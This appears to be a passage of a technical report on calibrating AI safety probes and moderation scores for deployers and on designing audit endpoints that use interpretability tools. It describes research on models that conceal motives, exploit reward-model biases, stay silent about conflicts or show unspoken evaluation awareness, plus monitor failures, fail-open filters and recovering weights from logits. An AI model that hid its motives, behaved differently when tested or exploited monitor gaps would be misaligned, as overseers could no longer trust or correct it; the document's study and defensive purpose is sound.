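The cheapest threshold is different in each column. When a miss costs $2,000, the middle threshold is the cheapest, even though 92% of its alarms are false.

Aldridge and Krawciw want a fraud system's owner to write these costs down, have people outside the team responsible for accuracy approve them, and keep their version history separate from the model's. Otherwise a team could lower the false alarm rate by quietly lowering the cost assigned to a miss, and the change would look like a technical adjustment.

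### Traffic that the provider did not test

A false positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless request, so it depends on how common each kind is. For example, a probe for hacking might flag 10% of harmless requests about security work and 0.05% of all other harmless requests. If security work makes up 0.5% of the provider's harmless traffic, the overall rate is about 0.1%. At a security firm where it makes up 60%, the same probe would flag about 6% of harmless requests, sixty times the provider's rate.

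OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to a less capable model. OpenAI warns that legitimate security work may trigger the classifiers and lets professionals verify their identity to avoid the disruption.

Hospitals face a similar problem with language about self-harm. Müller (2025) reported in *Azure OpenAI* that Microsoft's filter kept blocking psychiatric notes containing phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", which clinicians have to record. A Microsoft moderator agreed that the filter produces false positives on such notes. Customers can't switch the filter off themselves, though Microsoft considers exceptions for tightly controlled clinical systems.

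A hospital can't just raise every threshold, because some medical requests are dangerous. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk requests in realistic medical language. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of them, and some models trained on medical data did so for more than 60%.

Probes have the same weakness as text filters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 5% of negative cases in one subject area, then applied it in another, for every pairing of 20 areas. The median false positive rate in the new area was 7%, but it was at least 26% in the worst 5% of pairings. The probe still ranked cases almost as well in the new areas, so resetting the threshold for each area could fix much of the problem.

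The same threshold can produce different false-alarm rates even on two collections of general chat. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors set to flag 1% of harmless messages from one collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another. Resetting them to 1% on the new collection made them miss more of the 344 test requests. One monitor missed 270, up from 162.

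### Recalibrating with local cases

The bank can first apply the provider's threshold to its own traffic for a few weeks without acting on the alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes this kind of test, which keeps the detector fixed and compares its intended false positive rate with the actual rate on new harmless requests. Since harm is rare, almost all alarms will be false, so the share of requests flagged gives the bank a rough false positive rate before anyone labels the requests. Staff can then read the flagged requests and remove the harmful ones from the count to refine the estimate.

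If the rate is too high, the bank ranks its harmless requests by score and moves the threshold up until few enough remain above it. This takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose the bank puts its threshold just above the highest score among n harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below α, it needs

(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05.

That means at least 29 cases for a rate of 10% and 59 for 5%, according to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. The cases also have to be independent, so a thousand near-copies of one mortgage contract count as little more than one case.

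A large sample doesn't help if the traffic then changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity and chose a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. That would normally suggest a false-alarm rate below about 1.5%. When the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. The bank should test its threshold on a later month's traffic, and again when it adds a product or accepts a new type of document.

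*Gate AI* (2026) also suggests checking which threshold each source of data needs to reach the target rate. If payslips need 0.95 and contracts need 0.70, no single threshold will give the target rate for both.

To turn scores into local probabilities, the bank needs labels on both sides of the threshold. If staff label every alarm and one in 100 of the other requests, each of those other requests has to count 100 times. Platt scaling, a common choice for small samples, adjusts the score's logit with one multiplier and one constant. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, fitted it on 60 cases and preferred it to isotonic regression, which could overfit such a small sample. In the image-generator study by Xu and colleagues, recalibration changed up to 16.9% of decisions in one test group.

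Recall is much harder to estimate than the false positive rate because harmful cases are scarce. If the probe catches 45 of 50 known harmful requests, its estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way takes about 385 harmful cases, and in the example the bank would need about four million requests to get that many. The bank can't find the harmful requests the probe missed by sampling unflagged ones, since only ten of nearly a million are harmful. It will have to rely on past incidents and planted attacks, and both may be easier to detect than what a new attacker tries.

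Like calibration, a new threshold can't separate harmful and harmless requests that the probe gives similar scores. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes with AUCs of at least 0.996 on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests. At their original thresholds, the probes blocked between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. After recalibration on matched pairs, the error rate was still 23% to 33%. If the bank sees this pattern, it should ask for a better probe or add a different kind of check.

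### What the response should contain

The bank can do little of this with a bare 0.83. A usable record might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Sample value | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 | The bank has nothing to compare with its threshold |
| What it measures | Instructions to the assistant hidden in a supplied document, definition 2.1 | Staff look for the wrong problem |
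| Calibration population | Two million business requests from September 2026, 200 of them harmful; 0.1% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones scored at least 0.83 | The bank can't judge whether the figures apply to its customers |
| Uncertainty | Recall between 85% and 93%; this document is longer than any in the calibration set | An unfamiliar case looks as reliable as a routine one |
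| Model version | Build of 3 November 2026 | The bank can't trace a jump in alarms to a new model |
| Probe version | Hidden-instruction probe 7 | A new probe inherits the old threshold |
| Whether the probe ran | Completed, 4,212 of 4,212 tokens | A failed check looks like a low score |

The provider could send the calibration details once per probe version and refer to them in each response. Proving that the provider filled in the record honestly takes separate evidence.

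*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a similar interface. Its "oracle" is a safety evaluator, which may come from an outside vendor. Before an AI system takes a proposed action, the oracle returns a safety score for it and its uncertainty about that score. The customer's governance software adds a second uncertainty, which is high when auditors have checked few cases of that kind. The full reply also includes a threshold for each uncertainty and a version identifier.

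Recording the second uncertainty would also help the bank. In Malomgré and Simoens's hospital example, an assistant drafts a message to a patient who may have a side effect from a new medicine. The software holds the draft if the hospital has audited too little advice of that type, even when the oracle rates the message as safe with high confidence. The bank could likewise hold transfers based on any document type it has never tested.

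The oracle's score has no fixed scale, and the interface has no field for what the score measures or the population it is based on. The version identifier covers the oracle and its updates but not the model that proposed the action. No field shows whether the oracle ran, though the customer's software treats a late reply as a failure. Malomgré and Simoens tried the design on 15 patient-message cases with a simple stand-in for the oracle. After two updates, the number of cases sent to human review fell from nine to zero. They present this as a test of the software, not of clinical safety.

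The closest commercial equivalent comes from OpenAI, which can return moderation scores with a model's reply. A classifier produces these scores from the text and images, not from the model's activations. Each harm has its own score from 0 to 1, and an error object replaces the scores if the check fails. The scores also come without a description of the population used to calibrate them. OpenAI describes its test data in a separate document, which covers public datasets available in September 2024.

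### Choosing an action

The bank can set a different threshold for each action, because a false alarm is more disruptive with some actions than others. Logging a score takes almost no effort, so the bank can log all of them. Asking an employee to review a transfer takes a few minutes and delays the customer. Restricting tools for the rest of the session lets the assistant keep answering questions but stops it from moving money. Ending the session is the most disruptive if the alarm is false, so it needs the strongest evidence.

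Hossain and colleagues built a monitor of this graded kind, which examines an agent's planned tool calls and allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. Their cost function penalises letting unsafe plans through and failing to let safe ones through. It also adds a penalty for the action itself, which is 0 for allowing, 0.1 for revision, 0.3 for confirmation and 1 for blocking. The monitor relies mostly on fixed rules for detection. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, it uses a calibrated risk score to choose between blocking and confirmation.

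With the score, the monitor chose the right action in 64% of 128 synthetic cases, compared with 37% using rules alone. Changing the thresholds affected which action it chose, but not how many unsafe plans it caught. The monitor scores features of the plan, not activations, but the bank could combine a provider's score with its own rules in the same way.

A low risk score should never raise the limits on what an agent can do without human approval. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend two such limits, one on the value of any single action and one on the total value over a period. Fixed limits are needed because an agent can be confident and wrong, and the limit on the total is needed because an attacker can split one large transfer into many small ones.

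Timing also limits the choice. When OpenAI streams a reply, the moderation scores arrive only after the full reply is available, so a deployer that wants to stop harmful text before customers see it has to hold the reply until then. By contrast, a gateway can hold just the transfer.

### How deployers misuse good scores

The easiest mistake is to treat a missing score as a safe one. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if its filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that no filter ran. In OpenAI's system, an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in categories that the classifier can't check for images. A gateway that holds only content scoring above 0.8 would let both the unfiltered response and the image through. Gateway software can be set to block a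 request when the moderation check can't run, as API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* describes.

Updates to the probe can be just as hard to notice. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. A deployer that watches only its overall alarm rate could miss the effects of an update. In Aldridge and Krawciw's fraud simulation, a retrained model began to treat one group of customers as riskier for no good reason. The overall decline rate stayed at 12.5% and fraud losses barely changed, but wrongful declines rose from 11% to 25% in that group and fell to 5% for everyone else. The bank should keep a fixed set of its own requests, resend them regularly and compare the results by customer group and document type.

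Staff can also stop paying attention to alarms. *Gate AI* estimates, based on operators' reports, that users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its false alarm rate reaches about 1%. The number of alarms per reviewer may matter more than the rate. At five minutes each, the 1,090 alarms in the earlier example take about 91 hours to review, even though the false positive rate is only 0.1%. The second check leaves about 105 alarms, which take about nine hours. The bank can plant a few known attacks among the alarms to see whether reviewers still catch them.

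If one score combines several harms, a customer can't set a separate threshold for each. A hospital that needs to be lenient about mentions of self-harm would also have to be lenient about hidden instructions. False alarms also add up. If five probes each flag a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag 0.5%. OpenAI and Microsoft both rate each category of harm separately, but OpenAI also returns one overall flag. API7's gateway follows that flag unless the customer sets thresholds for individual categories.

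After a failure, the provider and the deployer can each blame the other. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions, and a reply in *New feature*, a thread on its developer forum, says the same. That advice is reasonable when the deployer chooses the threshold, but a deployer can't be responsible for a probe that the provider changed without notice. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend naming one person at the deploying institution who is accountable for the whole chain of vendors and components.

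A contract could make the provider responsible for the accuracy of every field in the record and for giving notice of changes. The deployer would be responsible for local testing, thresholds and actions. If the bank released a fraudulent transfer that had scored 0.83, it could tell from its log whether the probe had changed without notice, the threshold was too high or an employee had dismissed the alarm.

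## Answering auditors' questions about internal features

A risk score measures something the provider chose in advance. The bank's auditor may need to investigate a question that matters only in a single case, such as whether the assistant behaves well in audits because it detects that it is being audited. An audit endpoint would let an approved outsider query the provider's systems about such questions without receiving the model's weights.

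### One query from start to finish

Suppose the auditor has 200 test conversations and 200 real ones that customers have agreed to share. The auditor finds a feature labelled "text that tests an AI system" in the provider's catalogue and submits all 400 conversations with the feature's identifier. The provider's software runs the model on each conversation up to the point where the reply would begin, measures how active the feature is at each token and keeps the highest value.

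A raw activity of 3.1 means little by itself, so the endpoint needs a reference level. One choice is the level that the feature exceeds in 5% of a fixed set of ordinary conversations. To use invented figures, the response might then report that the feature exceeded this level in 118 of the 200 test conversations and 14 of the 200 real ones. It would include short excerpts from the auditor's conversations, centred on the tokens where the feature was strongest, and some public passages that also activate it. It would not include activations or the feature's vector, because the auditor can interpret the result without them and they could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model.

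The excerpts matter because the label may be wrong. If the feature was strongest on numbered headings and blank fields, which the test conversations contain and the customers' messages don't, it might be a feature for forms. To check, the auditor could submit 200 ordinary loan applications, which have a similar layout but wouldn't be mistaken for a test of an AI system. If the feature is active in about half of those too, the first result is no evidence that the assistant recognises audits.

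### Where the catalogue comes from

A provider would probably build its catalogue with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts. In a common version, the activity of feature i in an activation h is

f_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Training sets all the other quantities in these formulas. The vector d_i, which has a length of 1, is the feature's direction. Training minimises

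‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, so most of them are inactive at any one token.

For example, an activation might have only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5). If w_i is (1, 0, 1) and b_i is −0.5, the feature's activity is 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. If the feature's direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), it adds 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.2, 0, 1.6) to the rebuilt activation. The endpoint would report the activity, 2, but not the direction.

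A person or a language model then labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These labels can be wrong, and the catalogue can lack the concept the auditor wants, especially if that concept was rare in the autoencoder's training text.

### Asking for something outside the catalogue

An endpoint would be more useful if it also supported other kinds of query.

| Question | Tool | What the auditor receives |
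|---|---|---|
| How active is this feature in these conversations? | Sparse autoencoder | Activity levels and excerpts |
| Do the activations separate these two groups of conversations? | Probe trained on the auditor's labels | Scores for conversations left out of training |
| Does the model represent this conversation as a test? | Activation oracle | A short answer and its strength |
| What does this activation contain? | Natural language autoencoder | A few paragraphs of description |
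| Would the reply change without this feature? | Steering | Replies with and without the feature |

The probe is the simplest addition. The provider would train it as it would train a customer's probe, but on the auditor's labels. Software for training probes remotely already exists for open models. lmprobe's *Remote Execution* shows a user training a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, running on someone else's hardware, by supplying two lists of prompts.

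An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

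h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive, what tone the model's instructions specified, or which words came just before the activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

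One of the tests used 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on only two of three secret-keeping tests. That method starts the user's next message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. The bank's auditor should try text-only methods like this before paying for an oracle.

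The wording of the question also affects the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The oracle may favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers ask with the options in both orders and average the difference between the two answers' logits. If "evaluation" leads by 1.8 in one order and trails by 0.4 in the other, its average lead is 0.7. An auditor who asked only once could get either answer, depending on the order. The researchers also repeat the question for activations from three depths of the model.

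Oracles have more serious problems than word order. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers, vague answers and the lack of a way to verify answers. It also notes that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Such an answer could be correct but tell the auditor nothing new, since the auditor wrote the conversation. To check for this, the auditor can ask an ordinary language model the same question about the text and see whether the oracle does any better. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect specific concepts, so an auditor can put little weight on an oracle's "no" until it has answered "yes" on cases where the concept is known to be present.

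### Describing an activation without a question

The auditor may not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic for this situation. It uses two further copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

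‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the description added nothing to that guess, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To get them to use plain English, the researchers first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text behind each activation, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

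Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An auditor with a fixed catalogue would probably not have thought to ask about the user's native language.

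In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its own answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. The descriptions also showed signs that the model was aware of being evaluated, though it did not say so.

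However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

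All of these tests concern statements about the text, which anyone can check against the text, but nobody can check a statement about the model's suspicions that way. An endpoint should therefore return descriptions for several neighbouring tokens and mark what they have in common. If one description of the bank's assistant mentions a scoring rubric, the auditor has a lead, and the lead is stronger if eight out of ten neighbouring descriptions mention it. Even then, the auditor needs a test that doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

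### Whether descriptions help an auditor find anything

The researchers also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known secret. The model had learned from an invented academic paper about 52 supposed biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and succeeded if it found that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them.

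Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports success rates for agents without access to the training data, which outside auditors usually lack too. Agents with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, including the chocolate habit, but none for the motive that connected them.

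The improvement is large, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed, and the test favoured the method in two ways. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located the motive. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use would have to try several. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence found inside the model, because they thought the older rules undervalued it.

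Access to training data could matter more than access to activations. When the agents could search only the text from the model's first stage of training, which contained the fake paper, they did well without the descriptions, and adding them did not help. An auditor negotiating for access should also ask for a tool to search the training data, though a provider may find that harder to grant.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Training it on an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or about 576 GPU-hours. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing 50 activations in each of the auditor's 400 conversations would require about 10 million tokens. Sampling so few activations can also miss things. In one of Anthropic's tests, a sample of 50 tokens per response showed less awareness of being tested than the model's responses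 contained openly, because the open mentions took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. An endpoint could use feature readings, which take less compute, to pick out a few conversations and generate descriptions only for those.

### Rerunning a conversation with a feature suppressed

A reading shows that a feature was present, not that it affected the reply. *Steering* tests this by changing activations while the model runs. To suppress a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the provider subtracts its contribution:

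h′ = h − f_i d_i.

In the earlier example, this changes (2, −1, 0.5) to (0.8, −1, −1.1). The remaining layers then process the altered activation, and the model writes a new reply. The auditor chooses the feature and the conversations, while the provider makes the change and returns the original and new replies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions of an activation to steer Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number, but a rule in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one activation and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation at a single token made odd answers much more common. Adding a random vector had less effect, and the model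 still always answered with a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is fairly good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using.

Steering doesn't always work this cleanly. When the researchers edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced strange lines. If suppressing a feature for recognising tests makes the bank's assistant less careful, the auditor must rule out the possibility that the change made the model worse at everything. Testing the changed model on routine questions about loan terms would help the auditor check this.

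### Single neurons as the unit of a query

All of this assumes that a provider needs to train extra networks to find readable units. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting *neurons*, the model's own internal units, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the need for extra networks in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do.

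In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how strong an activation has to be to count. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, their activity is predictable, and short descriptions can capture what they do.

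Anthropic's results a few weeks later supported the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. In both cases, the neuron added "John". An automated description based only on what activated the neuron had missed this.

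Critics doubt that these findings make whole models understandable. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Even if each neuron is readable, the full explanation of a token may get longer as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed active on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

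The findings would give an audit endpoint a more stable unit to query. A neuron has a fixed address, such as layer 28, number 2760, and no one has to train an autoencoder before reading it. Its address usually stays the same after fine-tuning, even if its role changes, so an auditor could ask which neurons behave differently in a new version. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that single neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods.

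The provider's catalogue would have to list what each neuron adds to the model's activations as well as what activates it, with separate entries for its positive and negative activity. Many concepts would still need a group of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of them represented something related to the fact. The rule against returning vectors would also become stricter, because the vector a neuron adds is a column of the model's weights.

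### What outsiders can already request from open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US research service, already runs much of the infrastructure an audit endpoint would need. It hosts open models on shared hardware and lets remote users experiment on the models' internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that a user writes an experiment in ordinary Python, and the paper's software converts it to a graph of operations. NDIF inserts this graph into the model's computation and returns only the values the user has marked for saving.

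A user can read or overwrite the inputs and outputs of any component, compute gradients and train small additions to the model. In one example, a researcher sends the prompt "The truth is the" to a Llama model and sets three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token. The model then continues with a word such as "lie", which inverts the meaning. The same request format would work for the auditor's suppression query.

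NDIF also prevents users from directly accessing the stored parameters or making lasting changes to the shared model. Users need authorisation from a model's provider before they can use that model. NDIF offers free keys for models including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but according to lmprobe, only users in the United States can get access.

These limits are much looser than a commercial provider's would be. NDIF can return raw activations because anyone can download the models' weights and compute the activations themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service doesn't cover closed models such as Claude, but consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the design and keep their parameters secret. To avoid transferring large amounts of data, NDIF can calculate a result, such as the difference between two logits, on its own machines and send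 back only that number. A commercial provider could easily use the same method to answer queries without disclosing the underlying data.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, is closer to what the bank auditor needs because it requires less programming. Its collaboration with Anthropic lets visitors generate natural language descriptions of activations from several open models. Anthropic released the trained autoencoders for those models and the code to train more, but not those it built for Claude.

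Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish "grey-box" access, which exposes some internals, from "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters. NDIF comes close to de facto white-box access. A commercial endpoint with five fixed kinds of query would be grey-box. It would be much easier to secure, but auditors couldn't use it to run experiments that the provider hadn't planned for.

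### False findings

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions shown, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that test for causes have all produced plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

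In the paper's small demonstration, researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. They found parts of the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe also predicted this better than chance. The correlations disappear after correcting for the number of tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, but even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "awful" from "superb". Its success therefore shows that the words were present, but doesn't show that the network had worked out what the reviewer felt.

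The bank's auditor could make both mistakes. Suppose the auditor searches a catalogue of 65,536 features for any that differ between test and customer conversations, and accepts any difference with at most a 5% chance of arising by luck. About 3,277 features would pass even if none were related to tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of features, which lowers the acceptable chance to about one in 1.3 million. The gap between 118 and 14 conversations would easily meet that standard. But statistical significance can't show whether the feature represents tests, forms or a word such as "rubric", so the auditor needs other controls.

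As a baseline, the provider should repeat a probe query on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe separates the two groups with 93% accuracy on the real model and 88% on the random one, most of its success comes from the words. In the paper's own tests on probes, such comparisons eliminated some findings and made others much smaller. For a sparse autoencoder, a full comparison would mean training another autoencoder on the random copy. Comparing the feature with several hundred random directions in the real model takes less compute, but it shows only that the feature is better than an arbitrary direction. The auditor can't run either check without the provider's help.

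**Held-out tests.** The auditor should choose the feature and threshold using half of the conversations, write both down, and then run the query on the other half. Some conversations in the second half should differ in topic and layout from those in the first, since probes and sparse autoencoders often fail on new kinds of text. The auditor can also test cases where they know how the signal should change. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, their measure of evaluation awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations they tried. The bank's auditor could rewrite the test conversations in customers' style and look for the same change.

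**Causal checks.** The auditor should ask the provider to suppress the feature, and compare the result with the effect of suppressing random directions by the same amount. Suppose the assistant normally offers proper help in 190 of 200 test conversations. If that number falls to 150 when the feature is suppressed, but stays between 186 and 192 when each of 20 random directions is suppressed instead, the feature probably contributes to the behaviour. If suppressing the feature changes nothing, it may still matter, because models often have several ways of producing the same behaviour and one can compensate for the loss of another.

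A positive result isn't conclusive either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that several incompatible explanations can fit the same causal evidence equally well. The auditor could reasonably report that suppressing the feature made the assistant less helpful in tests, and by how much, but saying that the assistant "was pretending" would go beyond what the experiment measured.

### What the provider has to maintain

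The *feature catalogue* would take the most preparation. Each entry needs a label, examples of strong and weak activity, the layer it comes from and the results of any tests of the label. The catalogue should also describe the text used to train the autoencoder, so that auditors can judge which concepts are likely to be missing. Including only tested features will make the catalogue more reliable but smaller. A provider would do better to include untested features and mark them as untested, because auditors can run their own controls.

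Queries made weeks apart must also refer to the same system. Throughout an audit, the provider has to keep the same versions of the model, the autoencoder and any oracle, along with the instructions and tools that the deployer's product uses. Otherwise, the auditor could not tell whether a fall from 118 active conversations to 60 came from its rewriting or from the provider retraining something. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the model before an evaluation to detect substitutions.

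The endpoint should run on separate machines from those that serve customers, so that steering experiments can't alter customers' replies and large queries can't slow them down. Auditors can still share hardware with one another if the service accepts only defined operations, as NDIF does. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon instead lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model. Sharing a model isn't safe under that design, so each user needs a separate copy, which would be expensive for a provider with many auditors.

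*Query logs* should record who asked what, when, and on which versions. Tlaie and Farrell suggest making these logs tamper-evident so that investigators can rely on them months later. The logs would protect the provider against misuse and discourage the auditor from reporting selectively. A finding that a feature distinguished audits from real conversations is much stronger if the auditor tested only that feature than if it was the best of 5,000, and only the log shows how many were tested. The auditor should also keep a copy, since the log shows whether the provider refused or delayed any queries.

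Finally, the provider needs staff who can explain the catalogue, approve unusual queries and investigate odd results. Even deciding whether a description mentions a test takes care. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to design an automated grader for this, because many descriptions mention the format of a task without implying that anyone is testing the model. Two of them checked the grader by grading 186 descriptions by hand, and agreed with it 97% of the time. The auditor's staff will need confidentiality training and contracts that protect the provider's secrets. Tlaie and Farrell point out that these contracts must not prevent anyone from blowing the whistle.

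## Limiting what the signals reveal about weights and prompts

Before a provider opens an audit endpoint or returns more token probabilities, it has to ask what a recipient could work out from them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that providers want to hide their weights, architecture and training methods from competitors, and the details of their safeguards from people who would try to get round them. A signal computed from a user's prompt may also reveal the prompt. These risks come mostly from full logits and raw activations, which the bank doesn't need.

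### Why logits reveal the last layer

A model computes its logits with a single multiplication. If h is the final activation and W is the table of weights in the last layer, the logits are

ℓ = W h.

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. The count of numbers in h is the model's *width*.

Take a tiny model with a width of 4 and a vocabulary of 10 tokens, so that W contains 40 numbers. Each step produces ten logits, but they are always a weighted sum of the same four columns:

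ℓ = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + h_4 w_4.

Every logit vector the model can produce therefore lies in a 4-dimensional space inside the 10-dimensional one, much as every point on a sheet of paper lies in one plane of a room. If someone collects logit vectors from many different prompts, the first four will normally be independent, but every later one will be a combination of those four. The number of independent vectors stops growing at 4, the model's width.

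Those four vectors also span the same space as the columns of W, so they reveal W *up to a linear transformation*. The observer can write down W G, but doesn't know the 4 × 4 matrix G. Logits alone can't fully determine G, because

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h.

A model with the altered last layer, and activations altered to match, would produce exactly the same logits. G leaves up to 16 of the 40 unknowns in W undetermined.

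Publishing probabilities instead of logits hides little of this, since the softmax discards only a constant added to every logit. An audit endpoint should never return the final activation h along with the logits ℓ. That would be worse, because a recipient who had both for many steps could solve for W itself.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

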